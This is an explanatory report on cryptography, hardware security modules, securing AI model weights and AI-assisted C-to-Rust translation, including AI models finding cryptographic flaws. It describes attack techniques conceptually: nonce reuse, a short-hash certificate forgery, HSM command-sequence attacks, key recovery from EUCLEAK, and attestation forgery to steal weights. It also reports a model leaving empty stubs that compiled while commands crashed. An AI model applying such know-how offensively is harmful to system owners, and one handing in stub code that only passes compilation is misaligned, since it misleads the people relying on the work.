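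Designers allow for this shortcut, which cuts the work to roughly the square root of the number of possible secrets, so a 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2^128 steps to break. If someone found a method that needed only the cube root, about 2^85 steps, the billion computers would finish in under 14 hours, assuming each step took as long as one key test. A 384-bit curve would still take 2^128 steps with that method. Nobody has published such a method for standard curves, but the example shows how a mathematical discovery could break a curve that faster computers could not, and why a larger version of a weakened algorithm might be safe for a while.

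Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, would quickly break both Diffie–Hellman and RSA on a large enough quantum computer, though nobody is known to have built one. AES is much less exposed, because the best known quantum search still needs about the square root of the number of guesses an ordinary search needs, and gains little from running on many machines at once. The post-quantum transition therefore replaces key exchange and signatures and leaves AES in place. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) defines post-quantum cryptography as algorithms designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, so the transition is worth making even if a better attack on Diffie–Hellman and RSA turns out not to need a quantum computer.

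### Faulty code and stolen keys

Most attackers can exploit a mistake in the encryption software or obtain the key, so they don't need to solve a hard mathematical problem.

In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in some of the most popular cryptographic libraries. The flaws were in code for TLS, which protects web traffic; SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines; and AES-GCM, a mode of AES encryption that also detects tampering. Some of the flaws would have let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications. The algorithms were sound, but programmers had made mistakes implementing them.

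A small, well-known mistake in using AES-GCM can expose messages without the attacker having to break AES. For each message, the program must supply a number that it has never used before with that key. AES turns the key and the number into a stream of apparently random bits, which the program combines with the message. If the program repeats a number, two messages get the same stream, and an eavesdropper can cancel it out by combining the two encrypted messages. This leaves the difference between the original messages, which is often enough to work out both.

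Mythos Preview also found a certificate flaw in wolfSSL, a library that runs in billions of devices, and built a working exploit for it, according to Anthropic. When wolfSSL verified certain signatures, it did not check that the hash was long enough. A signature covers only the hash, so an attacker who finds a fake certificate with a suitable hash can make the signature fit. That would take an impossible number of attempts with a 256-bit hash, but only about four billion with a 32-bit hash, which one computer can easily make. An attacker could have used such a certificate to run a fake bank website that a device using wolfSSL would accept as real. The developers have fixed the flaw, but the fix protects only the devices that install it.

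Rust would not have caught this error, because a program can skip a check on a hash without accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. Cryptographic code needs its own tests and proofs as well as a memory-safe language.

Keys fail for more ordinary reasons, such as someone copying one from a server or a developer leaving one in published source code. A device can also generate a key that is easy to guess. If a cheap sensor derives its 128-bit key from one of only 2^32 starting values, a computer testing a million keys a second finds it within 72 minutes. Storing keys in hardware that never releases them makes them harder to steal.

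An owner can replace a stolen key and a developer can fix a faulty library, but if a hardness assumption fails, everyone who uses an algorithm based on it has to switch to another.

### Attacks on new and shortened ciphers

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks on algorithms themselves, both found with Mythos Preview. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was evaluating for post-quantum use. Finding it took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The second speeds up a known line of attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds instead of ten. Cryptographers attack shortened ciphers to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Neither result affected any system in use.

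Outsiders can check some attacks much more easily than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Nobody can check an improved attack on AES this way if it would still take longer than the age of the universe to run. A computer can check a formal proof of the speed-up, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

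### The lattice results of 30 November

NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

The problem behind ML-KEM is called learning with errors. In a small example, the secret is a pair of numbers, 3 and 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 17. Twice the first number plus seven times the second is 41, which leaves 7, but the owner adds a small error and publishes 8. Four times the first plus nine times the second is 57, which leaves 6, and the owner publishes 5. If the published results were exact, school algebra would recover the secret from these two equations. The errors hardly matter with two unknowns, but with hundreds they grow as an attacker combines equations, until they hide the answer.

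ML-KEM makes its keys much smaller by generating most of its equations from a few others, using a fixed pattern in blocks of 256 numbers. Mathematicians call the result a structured lattice. The pattern also gives attackers something to exploit. Unstructured lattices have no such pattern, but systems built on them are less efficient.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. An outside panel of cryptographers, some of whom had received the results two weeks earlier, assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a fixed number of blocks of size *n*, the running time is roughly

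*n*^(*c* log *n*) = 2^(*c* (log₂ *n*)²),

where *c* is some constant. This grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*, so it is a major theoretical result. What it means for ML-KEM depends on *c*. With *n* = 256, log₂ *n* is 8 and the running time is 2^(64*c*). If *c* were 1, the attack would take 2^64 steps, few enough to be alarming. But CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In this simplified formula, *c* would have to be more than 15.

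Existing attacks on the standards need much less computation than that and are still far from feasible. The new algorithm therefore overturned a belief about how quickly security grows with block size, but it did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Designers increase the security of these standards by adding blocks of size 256 rather than by making each block larger.

Anthropic also found no better attack on the mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its other papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence in their favour. The panel expects the attack on structured lattices to improve soon, but nobody knows whether it will ever become more efficient than existing attacks. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its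 standards. Woollacott (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat to post-quantum cryptography.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

A more serious warning followed on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency, NSA (2026), told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. NSA explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it added that these advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

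Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the next day that the discovery was new and valid. He said it concerned different algorithms from those in the lattice papers, which many people had assumed the agencies meant.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so patching a library will not fix them. The companies added that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

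The companies and governments have not named an algorithm or said what resources an attack would require, and none has reported that anyone decrypted real traffic. Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involves quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years' time but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, which is the best public clue to how serious the threat is.

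Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, has made the most careful attempt to fill the gap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are broken or much weaker than people thought. NSA's detailed guidance tells operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and accepts P-384 and RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would be a significant threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers.

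Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that an algorithm missing from NSA's list is not necessarily insecure, because NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each type. Its older list already asked for P-384 or stronger. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken. Cryptographers may call a curve "broken" merely because an attack on it is faster than it should be. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advises assuming that RSA is affected too.

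The inference about 256-bit curves is plausible, but it is based on the wording of a checklist and one anonymous source. The case for RSA's safety is even weaker, because the main evidence is that NSA tolerates RSA for now.

Secrecy gives defenders some time, but it leaves the owners of computer systems guessing what to replace first. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could cost far more than a planned one and take important systems down. The discovery may not stay secret for long, since two companies made it separately and a third could too. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a first look at findings. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not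 stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

CIRG had asked the companies to share more, including which systems they had attacked without success and how hard they had tried. That seems a sensible minimum, because defenders could use a list of failed attacks to choose which systems to move to, while attackers would gain little from it beyond a hint about which systems not to target.

### How much decades of failure are worth

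Cryptographers trust a hardness assumption mainly because capable people have tried for years to disprove it and failed. Recent results outside cryptography suggest that these failures deserve less weight than they used to get.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two places on a map, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* places. Computer scientists had long believed that no method could do noticeably better on either problem, and built many other results on those beliefs. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both beliefs. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened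 it.

The exponents fell only slightly, from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring any extra work the method needs at each step. No widely used cipher relies on either hypothesis, so the refutation has no direct effect on security. But it shows that experts can work on a problem for decades without discovering that a belief about it is false.

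A third result, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is closer to cryptography. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. CIRG notes that others have already used the refutation to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The panel knew of these attacks when it recommended continuing with ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

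| Target | In use now? | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK signatures | No | An attack makes them significantly weaker |
| AES-128 with seven rounds | No, the full cipher has ten | A known attack became faster |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Yes | A new quantum attack exists, but it costs far more than older ones |
| Algorithms not publicly named | Yes | Mathematical weaknesses confirmed, with their extent secret |
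| 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | Not in common ciphers | Both are false, by a small margin |

### Recorded traffic and hybrid keys

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a way to read it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. Changing algorithms protects only what people send afterwards, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy the attacker already holds.

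An organisation can estimate whether it is late in replacing its key exchange. Suppose its data must stay secret for *x* years, the replacement will take *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old key exchange in *z* years. If *x* + *y* is more than *z*, attackers will eventually read data that should still be secret. A hospital that must keep its records secret for 20 years and needs four years to change its systems is already late if the break is less than 24 years away. After the December announcements, it would be rash to assume that *z* is anywhere near 24.

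The usual first step is a hybrid key exchange. The browser and the website run an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM side by side, then mix the two secrets into one key, so an attacker must break both to recover it. The most widely available version, X25519MLKEM768, uses a 256-bit curve, but ML-KEM would still protect the traffic if Valsorda is right about those curves. Valsorda points out that NSA now explicitly allows this version, contrary to its earlier advice.

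If each half independently had a 5% chance of being broken within ten years, the chance of both being broken would be only 0.25%. The two risks are probably not quite independent, because the same AI model can be used against both. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient, which would make a joint failure less likely.

### Signatures, spare capacity and deadlines

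Signatures are less urgent in one respect, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts that kind of signature. An attacker in 2035 cannot forge their way into a login from 2026. But signatures are harder to replace. A new key exchange method protects each connection that uses it straight away, whereas a browser that accepts both old and new signatures remains open to anyone who can forge the old kind. Valsorda likewise says that a device is protected only when the last vulnerable "anchor", or root key that it trusts, is gone.

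Signature size is another obstacle. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Laptops can easily handle this, but a small controller may not have enough memory.

Keys built into hardware are the worst case. Many devices check their firmware, the software that starts them up, against a key fixed at the factory. NSA warns that owners may be unable to update the algorithms used for this check after purchase, and may have to replace the equipment. Anyone buying an industrial controller in 2027 for 20 years of service should first check how it verifies its firmware.

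For everything else, officials and cryptographers recommend agility, the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. NSA wants buyers to leave spare processing power and memory for algorithms that do not exist yet. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) attributes the need for agility to cryptography developing faster than people are used to. However, supporting several algorithms means more code that could contain mistakes, and an attacker may be able to trick two computers into choosing the weakest algorithm they share. Owners therefore have to switch off old algorithms as well as add new ones.

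| Who | What has to change | Target |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases, under NSA's current algorithm list | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own choice | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange in their most important systems | 31 December 2030 |
| UK organisations with high-value data | Highest-priority changes | 1 January 2031 |
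| US federal agencies | Signatures in their most important systems | 31 December 2031 |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the January 2027 deadline. The federal dates come from the White House order of June 2026, which also calls for a rule that would give many government contractors a deadline of the end of 2030. *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the British date has not changed since the December warnings.

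The dates around 2030 now look late for key exchange. The White House set its deadlines with future quantum computers in mind, months before the agencies announced the new weaknesses, and hybrids are already available. According to Soghoian, NIST will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, promised to help organisations move. These companies run many of the world's browsers, phones and cloud services, so they could change a large share of key exchanges through ordinary software updates. Hospitals and factories with old equipment cannot switch as easily.

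### A defence without AI that AI can weaken

Cryptography passes the removal test, but AI models have found weaknesses in it that people had missed, or at least had not published. An attacker can use a model to study a defence even if the defence itself doesn't use AI.

Better algorithms threaten cryptography more than lamps or masks, which work by physical processes. A better algorithm can weaken every copy of a cipher at once and expose messages sent years ago. Cryptography is therefore a hard barrier only as long as its hardness assumptions are true.

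The same research also helps defenders, who can test an algorithm before billions of devices depend on it. HAWK was still a candidate when Mythos Preview weakened it, so nobody had to replace it in the field. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that the timing of AI's progress at this work is about as good as it could be, because the world is already choosing new algorithms. Systems that survive the attacks will deserve more trust than those that only people have tested. Green makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that public-key cryptography needs.

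Even then some protection would remain. Certain signature schemes rely only on hash functions, and AES would still work between people who already shared a key. A one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once, needs no hardness assumption, because without the key every message of that length is equally possible. But somebody has to deliver AES and one-time pad keys securely in advance. Two embassies could do that by courier, while an online shop could not do it for each new customer.

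## Hardware security modules

Whichever algorithm an organisation chooses, it has to keep its private keys secret while its computers use them. If a program holds a key in ordinary memory, anyone who takes over that computer can copy it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate device, often a card in a server or a box in a rack, that stores the key and does the signing or decrypting itself. An intruder on the computer then can't copy the key, but may still be able to make the HSM sign or decrypt with it.

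### One signing request

Suppose a company signs its software updates. An administrator tells the hardware security module (HSM) to create a pair of keys. The device generates random bits in its own circuitry, uses them to compute the private key, and stores that key with rules on its use, such as allowing it to sign but not to be exported. It returns only the public key and a label for the private key.

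When an update is ready, the company's build server computes a 32-byte hash of it. The server proves its identity to the HSM and sends the hash with the label of the signing key. The HSM checks that this server may use that key, computes the signature, adds an entry to its log and returns the 64-byte signature. Customers' devices check the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the connection, and the HSM should have no command that outputs it in readable form.

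Devices break, so the company also needs a backup. The HSM can encrypt its keys and export the encrypted copy for a second HSM to load. To stop a single administrator from loading the copy somewhere unsafe, the company can give smart cards to five employees and require any three of the cards to load it. If each employee independently had a 5% chance of falling for a trick or a bribe, the chance of at least three doing so would be about 0.1%. The real chance is higher, because colleagues use the same network and tend to trust the same people.

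Group approval suits rare operations, such as exporting a key or signing a root certificate. A login service that signs thousands of times a second can't wait for three people to approve each signature, so it relies more on the HSM's log. If the log shows more signatures than the service issued, somebody has misused the HSM. The log doesn't include signatures a thief makes with a copied key, because those are made outside the HSM.

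### Tamper response and certification

Someone could also steal the HSM and open it. Better HSMs use sensors to detect this and then erase their keys. They also monitor temperature and voltage, because extreme cold can make memory chips hold their contents for longer after losing power, and a brief voltage drop can make a processor skip a check.

The US government's standard for these devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. According to NIST, they cover areas ranging from physical security to self-tests. The table gives atsec's (2019) summary of the physical requirements.

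| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, with a response when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Tamper detection all around the module, plus protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

Futurex, which sells HSMs, says that a Level 3 device under the previous version of the standard erases every unencrypted key when it detects tampering. *What Is FIPS 140-3?* (2026), a guide from another vendor, Entrust, describes validation as confirmation that a defined module has passed laboratory tests and an official review. Validation is useful to a buyer, but it can't show that the laboratory found every flaw or that the buyer set the device up properly.

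Tamper protection can itself be flawed. Vulnerability records from December 2025 describe weaknesses in several of Entrust's nShield HSMs that could let someone with physical access get past the tamper label, open the chassis without leaving evidence and reach a debugging connector. The connector was on the board that manages the chassis, not on the separate module that holds the keys.

### The stolen Microsoft key

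In 2023 a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to read people's email. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, a login server signs a token that identifies them, and the mail server accepts the token in place of a password. Anyone with the signing key can therefore make a token in any user's name.

The group accessed the inboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, according to TechSpot's *Government review criticizes Microsoft for security lapses in "preventable" Exchange hack*. It downloaded 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, The Stack reports. The State Department noticed suspicious activity on 15 June, before Microsoft did, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*.

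The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated the intrusion and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* traces the intrusion to operational and strategic decisions at the company. Microsoft had kept the key in "legacy" infrastructure with inadequate protection and had not replaced it for seven years.

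Nobody has established how the key got out. Investigators suspect that the group took it in late 2021 through an engineer's compromised laptop. Microsoft first suggested that the key had ended up in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, but later admitted that it had found no dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis is still that operational mistakes let the key leave the secure signing system.

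If Microsoft had generated the key in an HSM that did not allow export, neither a crash dump nor a laptop could have contained it. The group would have had to break into the signing system and stay there while it forged tokens, and the HSM would have logged every forgery. Instead, if the suspected date of the theft is right, the key still worked on any computer about a year and a half later. Microsoft had to revoke the key to stop the forgeries, whereas with an HSM it could have stopped them by removing the group from the signing system.

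An HSM would not have corrected Microsoft's other mistakes. The stolen key was meant for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made the mail service accept its signatures for work and government accounts too. An HSM will also keep using a seven-year-old key unless someone sets an expiry date. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it had moved its token-signing keys into HSMs and begun replacing them automatically.

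Removing an intruder doesn't cancel the signatures they have obtained. At 1,000 signatures a second, six hours of access yields 21.6 million. Signatures on login tokens that expire within an hour soon become useless, but customers' devices might accept a signed malicious update for years. Owners can limit the damage by capping how many signatures the HSM makes and how long each stays valid.

### Misusing a key without stealing it

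An intruder who controls the build server can send the hash of a malicious update to the HSM, which will sign it because it cannot detect from the hash that the update is malicious. Requiring people to approve each signature helps only if they can see what they are approving.

Hackers can misuse a protected key without extracting it, as they did when they stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Several employees had to approve large transfers with hardware wallets, small devices that guard a key much as a hardware security module does. The hackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, tampered with the web page that displayed the transfers, so the employees saw a routine transaction while their wallets signed a different one.

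An attacker can also extract keys using the HSM's own commands. In 2001 Mike Bond and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge described attacks that used only permitted commands, in an unexpected order. One worked on a type of HSM that banks used for cash machines. The bank built each machine's key from two halves, so that no single employee would know it, and the HSM combined the halves with XOR, which gives zero wherever two bits match. An insider could submit the same half twice to get an all-zero key, tell the HSM to encrypt the bank's PIN key with it, and decrypt the result outside the HSM. With the PIN key, the insider could work out any customer's PIN.

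A later attack by Bond and Piotr Zieliński reduced the average number of guesses needed to find a four-digit PIN from 5,000 to 15. The HSM reported only whether a guess was right, but the caller supplied the table that the HSM used to convert its encrypted result to decimal digits. By altering the table between guesses, an attacker could learn which digits the PIN contained.

Finding such command sequences is a search problem that can be automated without AI. In 2010 Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues built a tool that searched for them in the standard command interface for security devices and found attacks on 9 of 17 commercial products. AI models could plausibly do the same for less standard interfaces that nobody has checked. Owners can reduce this risk without AI by switching off every command they don't need.

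### Flaws in the chips

Two flaws in security chips made by Infineon, a large German manufacturer, went unnoticed for years. The first, ROCA, affected RSA keys. To save time, Infineon's software chose the keys' secret prime factors according to a pattern. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that the pattern left so few possibilities that an attacker could work out the primes from the public key.

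The software that generated keys inside the chip had been producing weak ones for at least five years, since 2012 or earlier, even though generating keys there is normally the safest practice. An attacker could break these keys without touching the chip. Breaking a common 2,048-bit key took at most about 140 years of work for one processor core, which they could spread over many rented machines for $20,000 to $40,000. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

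The second flaw, EUCLEAK, lasted longer but is harder to exploit. It concerns elliptic-curve signatures, each of which needs a fresh secret number *k*. If *h* is the hash, *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature and *d* is the private key, then

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*,

with all the arithmetic done modulo a public number. Everything on the right except *k* is public, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key.

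In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found that the duration of one step in Infineon's calculation varied slightly with *k*, and that the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the difference. The chip disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number, but Roche could recover the disguised value, which left only about four billion multipliers to try.

EUCLEAK requires physical access to the device, and the attack used equipment worth €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. Roche demonstrated it on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM from the same company, as vulnerable if its firmware is older than version 2.4.0. A locked server room, which did not protect against ROCA, is a good defence against EUCLEAK.

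More worryingly, the EUCLEAK flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, according to Roche's company, NinjaLab. Certification evidently misses some serious flaws, so an organisation with very valuable keys has reason to use HSMs from more than one manufacturer and require a signature from each.

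No AI model appears to have found a publicly reported flaw in an HSM. Manufacturers usually keep the code secret, and an attack like EUCLEAK requires someone to hold a probe over a chip. Neither obstacle is permanent, because a model that can find mistakes in cryptographic libraries could examine leaked or extracted firmware, and it could help a less experienced person interpret the probe's measurements. An HSM also does not help if the mathematics behind its algorithm fails.

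### Protecting AI models

AI companies want similar protection for their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The company can't revoke stolen weights as it can a stolen signing key. Keeping the weights safe also protects the company's lead over competitors, so the public doesn't get all of the benefit.

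*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from NSA and its partners, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the decryption key in an HSM. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk or backup. But processors need unencrypted weights to run the model, and an HSM built to process a 32-byte hash cannot run a model whose weights take up a terabyte. A much larger machine must therefore hold the unencrypted weights in memory, where an intruder could copy them without the key.

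Confidential computing narrows this gap. The processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's operating system can't read. It also signs a report, called an attestation, of what hardware and software it is running. In NVIDIA's design, the model arrives encrypted, and a separate service checks the attestation before releasing the key. Anthropic has published a design for running models this way, with the protected area either built into the AI chip or extended to it from an ordinary processor.

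This is weaker than an HSM against someone who can touch the machine. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, notes that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published one such attack, TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those keys can forge a report and have the model's decryption key sent to an unprotected machine.

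Thiergart and colleagues warn that existing chips cannot stop an attacker from extracting data by combining permitted operations. Bond and Anderson found the same weakness in bank HSMs.

### Slow cables and sealed modules

One remedy is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, since large files would then take a long time to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) suggests doing this, if necessary with cables that can't carry more, and gives the example of a server that outputs at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Because a thief could compress the weights or take only the most useful part, the report advises planning as if they were a tenth of their real size or less. For a one-terabyte model, a tenth is 100 gigabytes, which would take 28 years to get out at that rate.

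This limit is close to a hard barrier, because an attacker with a better AI model still can't push more data through the cable. It works well for a research server but poorly for a popular chatbot. A service that writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 100 gigabytes in seven hours. An intruder would still have to hide the weights in that traffic, but the limit would no longer prevent the theft. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

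RAND's more ambitious proposal is an HSM for the weights themselves. The sealed device would hold the weights and accept requests to run or adjust the model, but would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still put a finished "secure weight module" several years away.

An HSM that runs an AI model would be much harder to build than an ordinary one. Engineers would have to seal effectively a complete AI processor in a tamper-resistant case and make it work without an operating system, ideally losing less than 10% of its speed. The FIPS 140-3 standard would not be a sufficient guide, because its designers did not explicitly have attackers with a state's resources in mind. Gekker and colleagues cite industry estimates that developing tamper resistance against such attackers would take 18 months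 to four years. Cryptographers also spent decades working out which HSM commands are safe to allow, and nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models.

A company could protect the whole building instead. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is now enough to build such a facility for models that have finished training. The design includes data diodes, which are links whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. But the centre would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response and does not expect it to suit most commercial services.

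None of these designs prevents distillation, in which an attacker asks a model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. Gekker and colleagues consider this problem unsolved even for a perfect weight module, because the module has to give useful answers.

The methods behind a model are even harder to protect than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a company can gather its weights on a few secure servers, while its training techniques are spread across code, documents and employees' memories. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learned several years' worth of them in conversation could train a comparable model far more cheaply without attacking the hardware.

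## AI used to build and maintain these defences

A finished Rust program runs without AI, but AI may be the only affordable way to translate old C code into Rust. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. AI models now translate code for well under a dollar a line, though people still have to check whether the result works.

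### Three plans for replacing C

Wallach manages TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, the translations should match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work. Six teams started in June 2025. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports that one team, drawn from four universities, received $5 million.

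Older translators fall far short of that standard. For example, c2rust copies the structure of the C code and puts most of it in unsafe functions. In Wallach's example, it turns a three-line C program that prints a greeting into more than 30 lines of Rust, which still crash if the user gives no name.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants to use the newer tools straight away. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes spending $100 million to secure 100 million lines of open-source code before 2030. A new non-profit would pick widely used libraries with few maintainers, use AI to translate them into Rust, and help their users switch to the new versions. Most of the money would go on expert staff.

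In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, announced a goal of eliminating all the company's C and C++ code by 2030, at a target pace of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" (Thurrott, *Microsoft to Replace All C/C++ Code With Rust by 2030*). Conventional algorithms would map the code and guide AI agents in changing it. Hunt soon clarified that this was a research project (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft engineer sparks debate with goal to eliminate C and C++*, 2025), and ITPro's *‘1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code’* reports that Microsoft has no plans to rewrite Windows with AI. Arie van Deursen, a software engineering researcher, thought it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers could modernise millions of lines in months (*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*).

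### How well the translations work

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), from Intel's TRACTOR team, reports some of the most detailed results. The team's tool gives a language model one function or data structure at a time to translate, and rejects any translation that contains unsafe code or fails to compile. They tested it on 80 projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, which DARPA's evaluators had chosen for their awkward uses of memory. 75 of the translations passed all their tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 70 did with GPT-5.4. Both models are now out of date, so newer ones would probably do better.

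The team also translated about 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for the version-control program Git, without running tests along the way. This took about 4,600 steps at 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500. The result compiled and contained no unsafe code, but several commands crashed immediately. The model had left some file-handling functions as empty stubs, which still compile. Repairs took eight hours of human time and another $6.50 of AI use. After that, the official benchmark ran without crashing, and one of the broken commands gave the same output as the original on a test repository, though this checks only a small part of what the library does.

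*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for translating interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Interpreters often run code from untrusted sources, so their memory errors are especially dangerous. The system strips an interpreter down until it can do little more than print a message, translates that version, and then restores the other features in stages, testing each stage. All six translations passed every test the system had access to, and each passed between 62% and 92% of the new tests that the researchers had held back.

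The largest example is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| Program | Size | Cost of AI use | Result | Unsafe code |
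|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six interpreters | 6,000–23,000 lines each | $460–1,780 each | Passed all visible tests and 62–92% of hidden ones | None |
| libgit2 | 112,000 lines | About $2,500 | Some commands crashed before repairs | None |
| Bun | 535,000 lines | About $165,000 | Passed all tests, but 19 known regressions | About 3.5% of lines |

### Comparing the old program with the new one

The Rust compiler checks memory safety, but it can't check whether the translated program behaves like the old one. Wallach thinks producing evidence that the two programs are equivalent is harder than translating the code. Old code often has few tests and no specification beyond the code itself, and some of its behaviour, such as crashing when the user leaves out a name, isn't worth keeping.

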